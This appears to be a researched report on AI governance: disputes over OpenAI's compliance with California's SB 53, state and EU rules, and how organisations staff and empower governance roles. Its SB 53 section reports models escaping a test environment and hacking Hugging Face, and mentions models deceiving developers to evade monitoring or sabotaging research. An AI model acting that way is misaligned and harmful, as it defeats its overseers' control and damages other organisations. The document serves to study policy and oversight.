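The first public argument about whether a developer had followed its own framework came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company said it was treating a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging research, and alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place.

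OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such independence, so it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was clear. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

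OpenAI may have been sincere about what it meant, but it wrote an ambiguous rule and then decided how to read it, after classifying the model and before any outsider could object. Courts often interpret ambiguous contracts against whoever wrote them. If California's courts did the same with frameworks, developers would have a reason to write clearly, but no court has yet had the chance to do so.

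In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, "focused on specific regulatory obligations". In it, OpenAI said it would place each new model in a risk tier for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Forlini reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that OpenAI then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times.

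OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks. But that framework has no assessment for loss of control, so nothing in it could substitute for the missing tier for that risk. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, though SB 53 also requires a published summary of the results. On the public evidence, the September complaint looks stronger than the February one because it depends much less on how one reads an unclear sentence. However, both complaints come mainly from one campaign group, and no authority has ruled on either.

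### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other states have copied California's law, so the law itself is now an example of transfer. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has stricter reporting rules than California's SB 53 and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

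The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. A company that refuses to sign must still comply, but has to show it by other means. The European Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

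| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
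| Who receives the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a European fine of 3% of that revenue would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Office can also demand information and evaluate a model itself, whereas SB 53 gives no state agency the job of testing models.

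The Code's safety chapter also prescribes more of a framework's content. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and explain in advance why it would consider a given level of risk acceptable. This leaves less room for a framework that only describes an approach. But outsiders may never see the full framework. METR listed Mistral among the companies that had published no framework, but Mistral may have written one for EU regulators.

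The Code seems to have influenced what OpenAI published for California. The contents page of OpenAI's second framework uses terms from the Code, such as "systemic risk acceptance determination", and the framework sets risk tiers for the same four categories that the Code requires. One of them, harmful manipulation, is not in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. So the Midas Project is asking California to enforce promises that OpenAI probably wrote with European rules in mind. This is an unusually direct case of coercive isomorphism, and it suggests that vague laws may become stricter in practice when a company uses one document for several governments.

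### An incident that nobody had to report

SB 53's reporting rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered a duty to report, and that the public learned about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

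California's first AI safety law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State officials concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Legislators had written the definition for disasters, and the attack was a near miss. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a regulator could learn most from them.

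OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports the request. The concession is real but narrow, because the request describes almost exactly what had just happened at Hugging Face and would not obviously cover a model that sabotaged OpenAI's own research.

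The attack also started a dispute about OpenAI's thresholds. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the company's definition of "Critical" cyber capability, a level at which further development must wait for stronger safeguards. SB 53 gives outsiders no way to settle such a dispute. They can complain to the Attorney General, who has no standing team of model evaluators to consult.

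As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have reported a lawsuit or fine under SB 53. The Attorney General may still have found violations, since investigations are confidential and the law has been in force for only eleven months. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. The first official figures are due from January 2027, when the state must start publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints.

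### California's second thoughts

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, describes what the law's supporters hoped for. Governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 was supposed to produce the evidence needed for better rules. It relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence for them, and it gives government bodies the means to check on them.

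The first year brought more progress on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they say California still needs, among other things, a stronger system of evaluation and sufficient reporting of serious incidents. They also treat how detailed a framework should be as an implementation choice that the state has yet to make. Until it does, neither developers nor anyone who wants to complain can know whether a framework is too vague.

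Since finishing their work on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discusses all three organisations, which is a reason for some caution about its judgements of both the state and the AI companies. The first move also shows the state hiring people who understand frameworks, which it will need to do in order to check them.

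California has started moving away from letting companies set their own rules. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed laws to certify independent organisations that assess AI models and to regulate AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed the same month, citing agents that had defeated companies' security and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. The order led to a report in November, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises. The report recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI that designs its own successors.

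These recommendations are not yet law. Legislators introduced several related bills in December, but a draft federal act would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the federal draft in Congress at the time of the report. If it passed as written, California might have to stop at the stage where companies write their own rules.

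### When do companies keep promises to police themselves?

American air pollution law offers some evidence on whether government pressure makes self-regulation work. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of these facilities later complied better.

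They found that facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. A manager who fears punishment may promise anything to avoid it, whereas one who volunteers usually has their own reason to follow through. Frequent inspections then sustain that motivation and reassure the company that its competitors aren't cheating.

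The result about threats may partly reflect which facilities received them. If regulators mostly threaten facilities they already distrust, those facilities might have broken their promises anyway. Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. They conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

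SB 53 looks weak in this comparison because it obliges every large developer to make promises, even those that don't want to, and provides little surveillance afterwards. The independent testing that California proposed in November would be closer to what worked for air pollution. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Clean Air Act set emissions limits that applied whether or not a facility had promised anything. California mostly has no such limits for AI developers, so a broken promise matters more.

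### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a government requires disclosure but does little to check for it. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have had to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares the rate at which the tool selects each group with the highest rate for any group.

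In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody could tell whether the rest were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the employer decides whether its tool does. Suppose a company uses software to score applications, and its recruiters also read them. If the company decides that the score never outweighs the recruiters' opinion, it doesn't need an audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how it reached that decision. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that uses no software or one that is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

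The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences between groups. Hiring software in New York might be that fair, but it is at least as likely that employers with worse results stopped using the software or found a reason the law didn't apply to them.

The study dates from the law's first months, when many employers may still have been working out what to do, but a later audit was no more encouraging. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints about such tools. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's complaints line, three-quarters were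 misdirected. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence of compliance.

SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem. Few companies meet its thresholds, it is widely known roughly which ones they are, and a missing document is easy to notice. Outsiders spotted within days that Astra's risk tiers were absent.

But developers have similar discretion over whether an updated model is new enough to need a fresh assessment. SB 53 requires a new report when a model is "substantially modified" and lets developers describe in their frameworks how they decide what that means. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released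 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggested that the update had already been running on a new model. Google may have tested the update properly, but the public had no way of knowing.

### Practice or paperwork?

The case for legal mandates is strongest when the alternative is a voluntary pledge. Several companies that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework missed the deadline. SB 53 requires every large developer it covers to publish one, and a developer that weakens its framework must do so publicly and give a reason. The law also let critics cite particular clauses in OpenAI's documents and allege a breach, which forced the company to explain how it interpreted its own rules. Mandatory disclosure may be as much as legislators can sensibly require while the technology changes this quickly. The American Enterprise Institute calls it the right starting point, and Gallagher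 notes that the policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of prescription as arguably a strength.

The opposing argument is that companies respond to such a law by producing documents that satisfy it. Anthropic's compliance framework is the clearest example, and auditing it would be of limited help. As Gallagher observes, an audit would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it requires so little. Voluntary certification has the same weakness when auditors examine a management system instead of its results.

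So far, the evidence that SB 53 changed what developers publish is stronger than the evidence that it changed how they test or release models. The known changes in conduct, such as OpenAI's new monitoring proposals, followed an embarrassing incident that the law did not cover. This might change after the first enforcement case, since every developer would learn from a single judgment about an ambiguous clause how literally to take its own framework.

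Gallagher would prefer to copy financial auditing, where companies don't write the standards they are audited against. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark have proposed an AI version in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to work out the technical methods. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised California on its November recommendations, and the independent verification organisations in the new state law resemble the proposal. These organisations would still need definite standards to check against, and if California certifies them before it sets the baseline standards, they will start by checking companies against whatever the companies chose to write.

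## Who carries out AI governance in an adopting organisation, and with what authority?

Most organisations that adopt an AI governance framework are banks, hospitals, manufacturers and other users of AI, and they often buy their AI from someone else. Laws like SB 53 don't apply to them, and few have a safety team. Most of the people who carry out the framework will be employees who already have other duties.

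### How far ordinary organisations have got

Most large organisations already have AI governance on paper. The AAA-ICDR Institute's *The AI Governance Gap* reports a 2026 survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these, 87% had formal AI principles or policies, but only 22% said the arrangements worked effectively in practice. Another 56% said they had good structures but carried them out inconsistently, and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice. This looks like decoupling, although here the leaders themselves acknowledge the problem.

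Coverage was also much lower once a system left development. While 72% of the organisations applied governance during development and testing, 37% did so when deciding whether a system was ready to deploy, 44% when monitoring it afterwards, and 4% when retiring it. This is a problem for a company that buys its AI, because the supplier has done the development and the company decides whether to deploy the system, how to monitor it and when to retire it.

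In a November 2026 survey by the Diligent Institute and the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 41% of about 200 general counsel and other senior legal executives said their organisations did not yet have a basic AI governance framework (Sugue, *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn*, 2026). That leaves 59% with one, compared with 87% in the other survey.

Much of the difference may come from the surveys' wording. The 41% consists of 14% with no formal approach and 27% that were still developing policies and guidelines. A company that has published AI principles but is still writing its policies could truthfully belong to the 87% in one survey and the 41% in the other. Counting the 27% as having something formal would raise Diligent's figure from 59% to 86%.

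That close match may be a coincidence, because the samples differ too. The AAA-ICDR Institute surveyed only organisations with large revenues, and its respondents included technology leaders and other executives. Diligent surveyed only lawyers, who may not know what the IT department has written. In the AAA-ICDR survey, IT staff took part in AI governance decisions at 80% of organisations, and legal and compliance staff did so at 35%.

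Other surveys have used stricter questions. Netrio (2026), which manages IT for mid-sized companies, published a survey of 401 US IT leaders at organisations with 200 to 5,000 employees. Only 26% said that AI was scaled and governed across the whole company. According to RCP (2026), a trade publication, 42% had a formal AI policy with actively enforced controls. In earlier research by the British standards body BSI, 24% of organisations reported having an AI governance programme.

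| What the organisation says it has | Share | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal AI principles or policies | 87% | AAA-ICDR Institute |
| At least a basic AI governance framework | 59% | Diligent and Wilson Sonsini, in Sugue |
| A formal AI policy with actively enforced controls | 42% | Netrio, in RCP |
| AI that is scaled and governed across the company | 26% | Netrio |
| An AI governance programme | 24% | BSI |
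| Governance that works effectively in practice | 22% | AAA-ICDR Institute |

Different people answered each survey, so the table doesn't show the same companies dropping out one stage at a time. All the figures are self-reported, and most of the sponsors would benefit if readers decided that their own organisations' governance was inadequate, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. Diligent sells governance software to boards, Wilson Sonsini sells legal advice, and BSI certifies management systems. The AAA-ICDR Institute belongs to the American Arbitration Association, which charges for resolving disputes.

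Small businesses seem to be much further behind. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, from the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce (KVK), reports that half of Dutch entrepreneurs did not know about the EU's AI Act, 7% were well informed about it, and only 2–3% were actively preparing.

An organisation can know about a framework without adopting it. Kolo's *From Framework to Practice* (2025), a paper on what helps and hinders adoption in mid-sized enterprises, describes this gap between awareness and adoption for the NIST AI RMF, and Simons and Broniatowski set out to explain it with their simulation. They suggest that the staff who see a problem often can't get it to anyone with the power to fix it. If they are right, the gap should be visible in the jobs that organisations have created and the powers attached to them.

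### Which roles exist

The best available count of AI governance jobs is *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026), in the journal *Businesses*. The researchers spent seven months compiling a list of organisations from company websites, job advertisements, annual reports and similar sources. They emailed a questionnaire to senior staff who worked with AI and encouraged them to forward it to other qualified people. They received answers from 351 organisations across six world regions, and 73% of those organisations were already using AI.

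The questionnaire covered six roles: a chief AI officer, an AI ethics officer, a responsible AI lead, an algorithmic auditor, an AI risk or compliance officer, and a governance committee. It also covered seniority, resources, authority and how mature the respondents thought their governance was. The researchers used cluster analysis, which groups similar answers, to sort the organisations into four profiles.

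| Profile | Share of organisations | Typical arrangement | Average self-rated maturity, from 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absence | 20.5% | No formal AI governance role | 2.94 |
| Symbolic | 24.8% | Few formal roles, with little authority or money | 1.92 |
| Operational | 32.2% | Roles inside operating departments, with some authority but weak support from the top | 2.57 |
| Institutionalised | 22.5% | Several roles, with more authority, resources and senior involvement | 3.81 |

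Strangely, organisations with no governance roles rated their governance as more mature than those in the symbolic and operational groups did. One possible reason is that organisations often discover their problems only after they appoint someone to look for them. The unit that Matching Michigan transformed, for example, discovered its problems when its staff began counting infections. Whatever the reason, this result makes it harder to trust surveys in which leaders rate their own governance.

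Of the 284 organisations that answered a question about their most senior AI governance role, only 22 (8%) placed it among the top executives. A third placed it at vice-president or director level, and 43 had a committee with no formal leader. No more than about 4% of organisations in any region had algorithmic auditors.

Few of these roles had much power. Among the 285 organisations that answered the question about authority, 20% said the role could approve or veto AI systems. Another 40% described it as advisory but influential, and a third said it was symbolic or limited to documentation and compliance. More than a quarter of respondents did not know whom the role reported to, although the researchers had looked for people who understood their organisation's governance.

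The shares are probably too high for organisations in general, because the researchers looked for companies that already showed some sign of using AI or caring about its governance. The profiles are also partly a matter of judgement, since the researchers chose four groups because they were easy to interpret. They formed these groups partly from the self-rated maturity scores.

Another problem is that too many organisations described their most senior role. The published breakdown implies that about 137 organisations had none of the six roles and 214 had at least one, but 284 answered the question. At least 70 of them must have been describing some other role, perhaps an IT director who looks after AI among other duties. The exact percentages for seniority and authority are therefore unreliable, but they would have to be very wrong for a right of veto to be common.

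### Persuasion instead of authority

An earlier study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), shows what the job is like for people without that right. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom were current or former AI ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. The firms had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees, and all but one interviewee had a graduate degree.

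The ethics staff lacked the power to require changes. Product teams were usually friendly and often said they wanted to help, but no rule obliged them to follow the ethics staff's advice. Ethics staff therefore had to persuade people one at a time. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, tried to find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting results. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered instead to help teams make a better product.

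This sometimes worked, but the outcome depended on who happened to be on the product team. Ethics staff spent more time with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that did not, although careless teams may need the most help. A director who oversaw automated systems told the researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, even though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

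Persuasion also depends on relationships, and the companies kept breaking these up by reorganising their teams. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what colleagues had already tried. A written right to review a product would be more likely to survive a reorganisation than an understanding between two people who no longer work together.

The staff also took personal risks. Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company, but he left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem close to a launch. He would then have had to become a whistleblower, and he saw no protections for doing so. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work.

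The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. This could bias the results in either direction, since contented staff may have had less reason to talk and those with the worst experiences may have had the most to lose by talking. The study appeared before any company had published a frontier safety framework, so it is partly out of date.

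More recent surveys support much of what Ali and colleagues found. Few of the roles in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* carry a veto, which suggests that governance staff lack authority outside technology companies too. Ali and colleagues also found that product teams often came to ethics staff too late. Similarly, a lawyer at a pharmaceutical company told the AAA-ICDR Institute that the company's digital team often gets "70% of the way" through planning a new system before bringing in legal staff.

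Processes for escalating problems may have improved, at least among heavy users of AI. In the AAA-ICDR survey, only 33% of organisations had a clear process for passing problems with an AI system up to someone who could resolve them, but the figure was 63% among those that used AI extensively and 3% among those whose use was limited. Organisations may build these processes as they gain experience, although better-managed ones may just be quicker to adopt AI. The law has also changed. SB 53 might now protect someone in Dave's position at a frontier developer in California if the danger was catastrophic and assessing it was part of the job, but it probably would not protect a specialist dealing with biased lending software.

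### Headcount, expertise, independence and the right to stop a project

An organisation that says it needs more people for AI governance could be short of four different things. Of these, hiring reliably provides only headcount, meaning enough hours to do the work. Among the organisations in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* that described their resources, just under half had a team of at least two people for AI governance, and a fifth shared the work among several teams.

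Expertise is harder to get because many employers want the same people. The IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, lists a shortage of qualified staff among the main challenges in its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. Companies are responding partly with training. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, reports that 33% of organisations now train all their employees in AI, up from 22% in 2025. General training can help employees recognise a chatbot's bad answers, but it won't teach them to design a test for bias in lending.

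Independence means that the person who checks a system neither gains from its launch nor reports to someone who does. Organisations don't seem to put much weight on it. When the AAA-ICDR Institute asked what makes an outside adviser on AI governance credible, 62% of respondents named deep technical understanding as a top factor and only 11% named neutrality. That preference is reasonable if the adviser is helping to build the governance system, but much less so if the adviser will audit it.

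The right to stop a project is separate from all of these. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had expertise but could not stop a launch. Outside auditors may have both expertise and independence but no power. Ali and colleagues cite research by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that the organisation did not carry out. A chief executive has full power to stop a project but usually has little time to examine it and a strong interest in its success.

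Copying a framework provides none of the four, and an organisation that gets one can't assume the others will follow. The right to stop a project costs the least to grant but is probably the least popular with other managers. Michigan's hospitals needed no new post for it, only nurses already on staff and someone senior to support them.

### Are resources the problem?

The AAA-ICDR Institute argues that a shortage of resources does not explain why governance fails. Asked what most distinguishes organisations that govern AI well, 68% of its respondents chose strong collaboration among legal, technical and business teams. Only 6% chose adequate resources, the least common answer.

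This is surprising given how many organisations have nobody in charge of AI governance, but respondents were choosing what separates good organisations from bad ones, which is different from what an organisation needs. If every hospital in a survey has running water, nobody will say that water makes the best ones better. Every organisation in the AAA-ICDR survey had at least $100 million in revenue, so most could have afforded to hire a few more people.

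The options also overlapped. Respondents named dedicated governance roles as a separate differentiator, but these roles cost money. Collaboration also uses resources, since a lawyer who attends early design meetings has less time for other work. Some respondents who thought their organisation needed more staff could easily have chosen one of these answers instead of "resources".

Whether a lack of resources comes up also depends on who is interviewed. Senior executives help set the budget, so blaming a lack of resources would mean criticising their own decisions. Ali and colleagues' interviewees, who had to ask other teams for money, raised the subject readily. They wanted funds to replace faulty data, time to test products for fairness, and more authority. *Bridging the Gap* (Lee, 2026), a review of AI governance research, cites Stahl and colleagues' finding that organisations are more likely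 to adopt cheap measures such as ethics training than expensive ones such as independent audits. Cost therefore seems to affect what organisations do, even if their leaders rarely mention it.

The 6% figure is still a useful warning to large companies. More than half of the respondents said they had good structures that staff followed inconsistently, and hiring more people without giving them authority would probably not change that. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* can't determine the relative importance of money and authority, because organisations with more of one also tended to have more of the other.

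The figure hardly applies to smaller organisations, because the survey left them out. These organisations often lack the money, infrastructure and expertise to adopt AI at all, according to *What Do AI Standards Mean for Small and Medium Enterprises?* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### A medium-sized company with a large developer's framework

Suppose an insurer with 200 employees buys an AI assistant that reads claims, recommends whether to pay them and drafts letters to customers. A new director, who used to work for a large AI developer, suggests adopting that developer's safety framework. The insurer would first have to cut much of the framework. It has no reason, for example, to test whether its assistant could help someone build a biological weapon.

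A general standard would give a smaller adopting organisation more help with adapting governance to its size than a developer's own framework does. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) points out that NIST tells organisations to fit its generative AI recommendations to their own requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A developer that wrote a framework for itself had no need to explain how a company with 200 employees should scale it down.

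After removing the irrelevant tests, the insurer still has to decide who will do the rest. This is one reasonable arrangement.

| Role in the developer's framework | Who could do it at the insurer |
| --- | --- |
| Owner of the system | The head of claims |
| Researchers who test the model | The supplier for general safety tests, and an IT analyst who runs the assistant on old claims |
| Specialists who interpret the results | An experienced claims handler, and an outside lawyer when needed |
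| Security team that protects the model's weights | The supplier for the weights, and the IT manager for access and customer data |
| Staff who monitor the system and handle incidents | The IT manager, with a named deputy |
| Safety advisory group | A monthly meeting of the head of claims, the IT manager and the compliance officer |
| Executive who can stop a release | The compliance officer |
| Internal auditor | An outside auditor for a few days a year |
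| Board oversight | One existing director, who receives the auditor's report directly |

Nobody at the insurer works on AI governance full time. The IT manager can look after security, monitoring and incidents because these jobs need similar knowledge and rarely conflict. The insurer also has a compliance officer, which a software company of the same size might not. Without one, the software company would have to give the power to stop the assistant to someone like the finance director, who would need more help to understand the test results.

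Three of the roles have to stay with different people. The head of claims wants the assistant to work because it will clear the backlog, so they should not decide whether it is safe enough to use. The compliance officer should not audit the assistant after approving it, because finding a serious fault would mean admitting a mistake. The auditor must be independent of both. The insurer therefore needs at least three people, however little work there is. If a developer with 5,000 employees had 50 people on safety, the same proportion would give the insurer only two.

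Outsiders can also have conflicts of interest. A consultant who designs the insurer's framework should not audit it a year later, and neither should anyone who earns a commission from the supplier. A lawyer who defends the insurer in disputes over claims may prefer that problems go unrecorded. The insurer can buy expertise and some independence, but it can't buy the authority to stop the assistant in the same way. Its managers could promise not to use the assistant without a consultant's approval, but they could later end the consultant's contract.

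The arrangement would first be tested when something went wrong. Suppose the supplier updates the model, and a claims handler notices that the assistant is telling customers they have 30 days to appeal when they have 60. The handler tells the IT manager, who checks a sample of recent letters and finds the same mistake in one in ten. The head of claims wants to leave the assistant running while the supplier fixes it, but the compliance officer turns off the letter-writing feature that afternoon and has staff send corrections. Three months later, the auditor checks how long the response took and asks why nobody tested the update before customers received the letters.

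If the insurer had copied only the framework's wording, the handler might have told only the head of claims. The head of claims might well have done the right thing, but the customers would have depended on that one person's judgement. Frameworks don't always help an adopter foresee such gaps. *Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments* (2026) examines where existing frameworks don't specify clearly enough what is expected of each role. Even among frontier developers, few document a dedicated risk executive, so the insurer's director may have few examples of that role to copy.

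The compliance officer's power also depends on whether the insurer can manage without the assistant. If the insurer has dismissed half its claims handlers, switching the assistant off would leave customers waiting weeks for their money, and the compliance officer would be pressed hard to leave it on. The insurer should decide how it would process claims by hand before it gives anyone the right to stop the assistant, and it should keep enough trained staff to do so.

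A much smaller organisation can't separate the roles this way. In a two-doctor medical practice, the person who buys an AI tool for writing up consultations may also be its main user and the only person who could withdraw it. Lee cites a survey of New Zealand primary care by Ballantyne and colleagues in which only 66% of respondents had read the terms and conditions of such a tool, and 59% reported asking patients for consent. A practice like this needs a short checklist to complete before using the tool, and preferably an outside organisation, such as a regional health body, that has already checked the supplier.

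CSET advises small and medium-sized companies to assess honestly whether they can support AI at all, and does not treat "no" as a failure. If the insurer can't find three suitable people, it could still use the assistant to summarise claims for a handler who reads the originals anyway, and leave decisions and letters to its staff.

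## Do the incentives inside and between organisations favour following the framework?

Suppose an insurer's compliance officer delays an update to its claims assistant for two weeks so that an analyst can test it. The head of claims feels the effects immediately, because the backlog grows and staff have to work late. The testing may spare some customers a wrong letter, but customers have no reason to report receiving a correct one. At the end of the year, the head of claims can tell the board about the backlog and the late nights, but the compliance officer can only guess how many wrong letters the delay prevented.

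The work of testing also falls on one team, while the benefit goes to customers, the lawyers who would have handled their complaints, and whoever runs the assistant next year. A manager judged only on the backlog will therefore test too little, even if testing is worthwhile for the company.

Companies notice when governance slows or complicates their work. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents in a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one initiative. That is a low bar, since one affected initiative is enough. But the same people could not reliably say in any survey how many incidents a review had prevented.

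### Why teams cut prevention

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why companies give up on improvement programmes that work. Careful studies had found that companies seriously committed to Total Quality Management, a method for reducing defects, outperformed their competitors. Yet fewer than 10% of the 1,000 largest US companies had a well-developed programme. Repenning and Sterman spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built simulations of what they saw.

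Repenning and Sterman start from the idea that a team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it gets done in each hour, which they call its capability. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and fixing the causes of defects. A manager who is behind target can ask for more work or for a better process, but a better process takes months, sometimes years, to raise output, so managers usually ask for more work. Once staff can't stay any later, they find the extra hours by skipping maintenance and documentation. Output rises at first because capability takes a while to decay. Then output falls, the team is further behind than before, and staff cut preventive work again. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*.

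In an invented example, a team has 40 hours a week to look after an AI assistant. It spends 28 hours shipping updates, which take four hours each, 8 hours testing them, and 4 hours repairing faults that customers find. The team falls behind, so its manager cancels testing. From the second month, weekly repair time grows by four hours each month. The manager brings testing back after five months, and from the seventh month weekly repair time falls at the same rate.

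| Month | Hours testing | Hours repairing | Hours shipping | Updates per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cut | 8 | 4 | 28 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 28 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 (testing resumes) | 8 | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 28 | 7 |

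Over the first five months the team averages seven updates a week, the same as if it had kept testing, but by the end of that period it ships only five a week and is still slowing. Bringing testing back makes things worse at first, because the team has to test new updates while still repairing old ones. Over all ten months it ships a seventh fewer updates than if it had tested throughout. But a manager promoted after month two would leave with an excellent record, and the successor would be blamed for month six.

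Managers also tend to misread the early rise in output. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager needs six more hours of work a week from each person and applies pressure. Staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement. The manager sees only the six hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When output later falls, the manager sees more pressure as the obvious answer.

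Over time, companies in the capability trap promote people who rescue failing projects, and those people promote others like themselves. Staff also learn to hide problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed defects, hoping somebody else would have to admit to a delay first. Another company hired "compliance managers" whose only job was to make engineers follow a new development process. This sounds much like a common way of introducing an AI governance framework, and Repenning and Sterman's account suggests that it would fail if the engineers had no time to do what the process required.

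The case studies make this account convincing, but they can't show how common the trap is, and none of them involved AI. The problem is worse for AI governance because the team that skips testing may not bear the consequences. In the invented example, the team had to do the repairs itself, so it eventually saw the mistake in its own figures. If the untested updates instead made the assistant refuse valid claims, and most of the customers didn't appeal, repairs would stay at four hours a week, the team would keep shipping nine updates, and its manager would never see a reason to bring testing back.

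### What AI staff report

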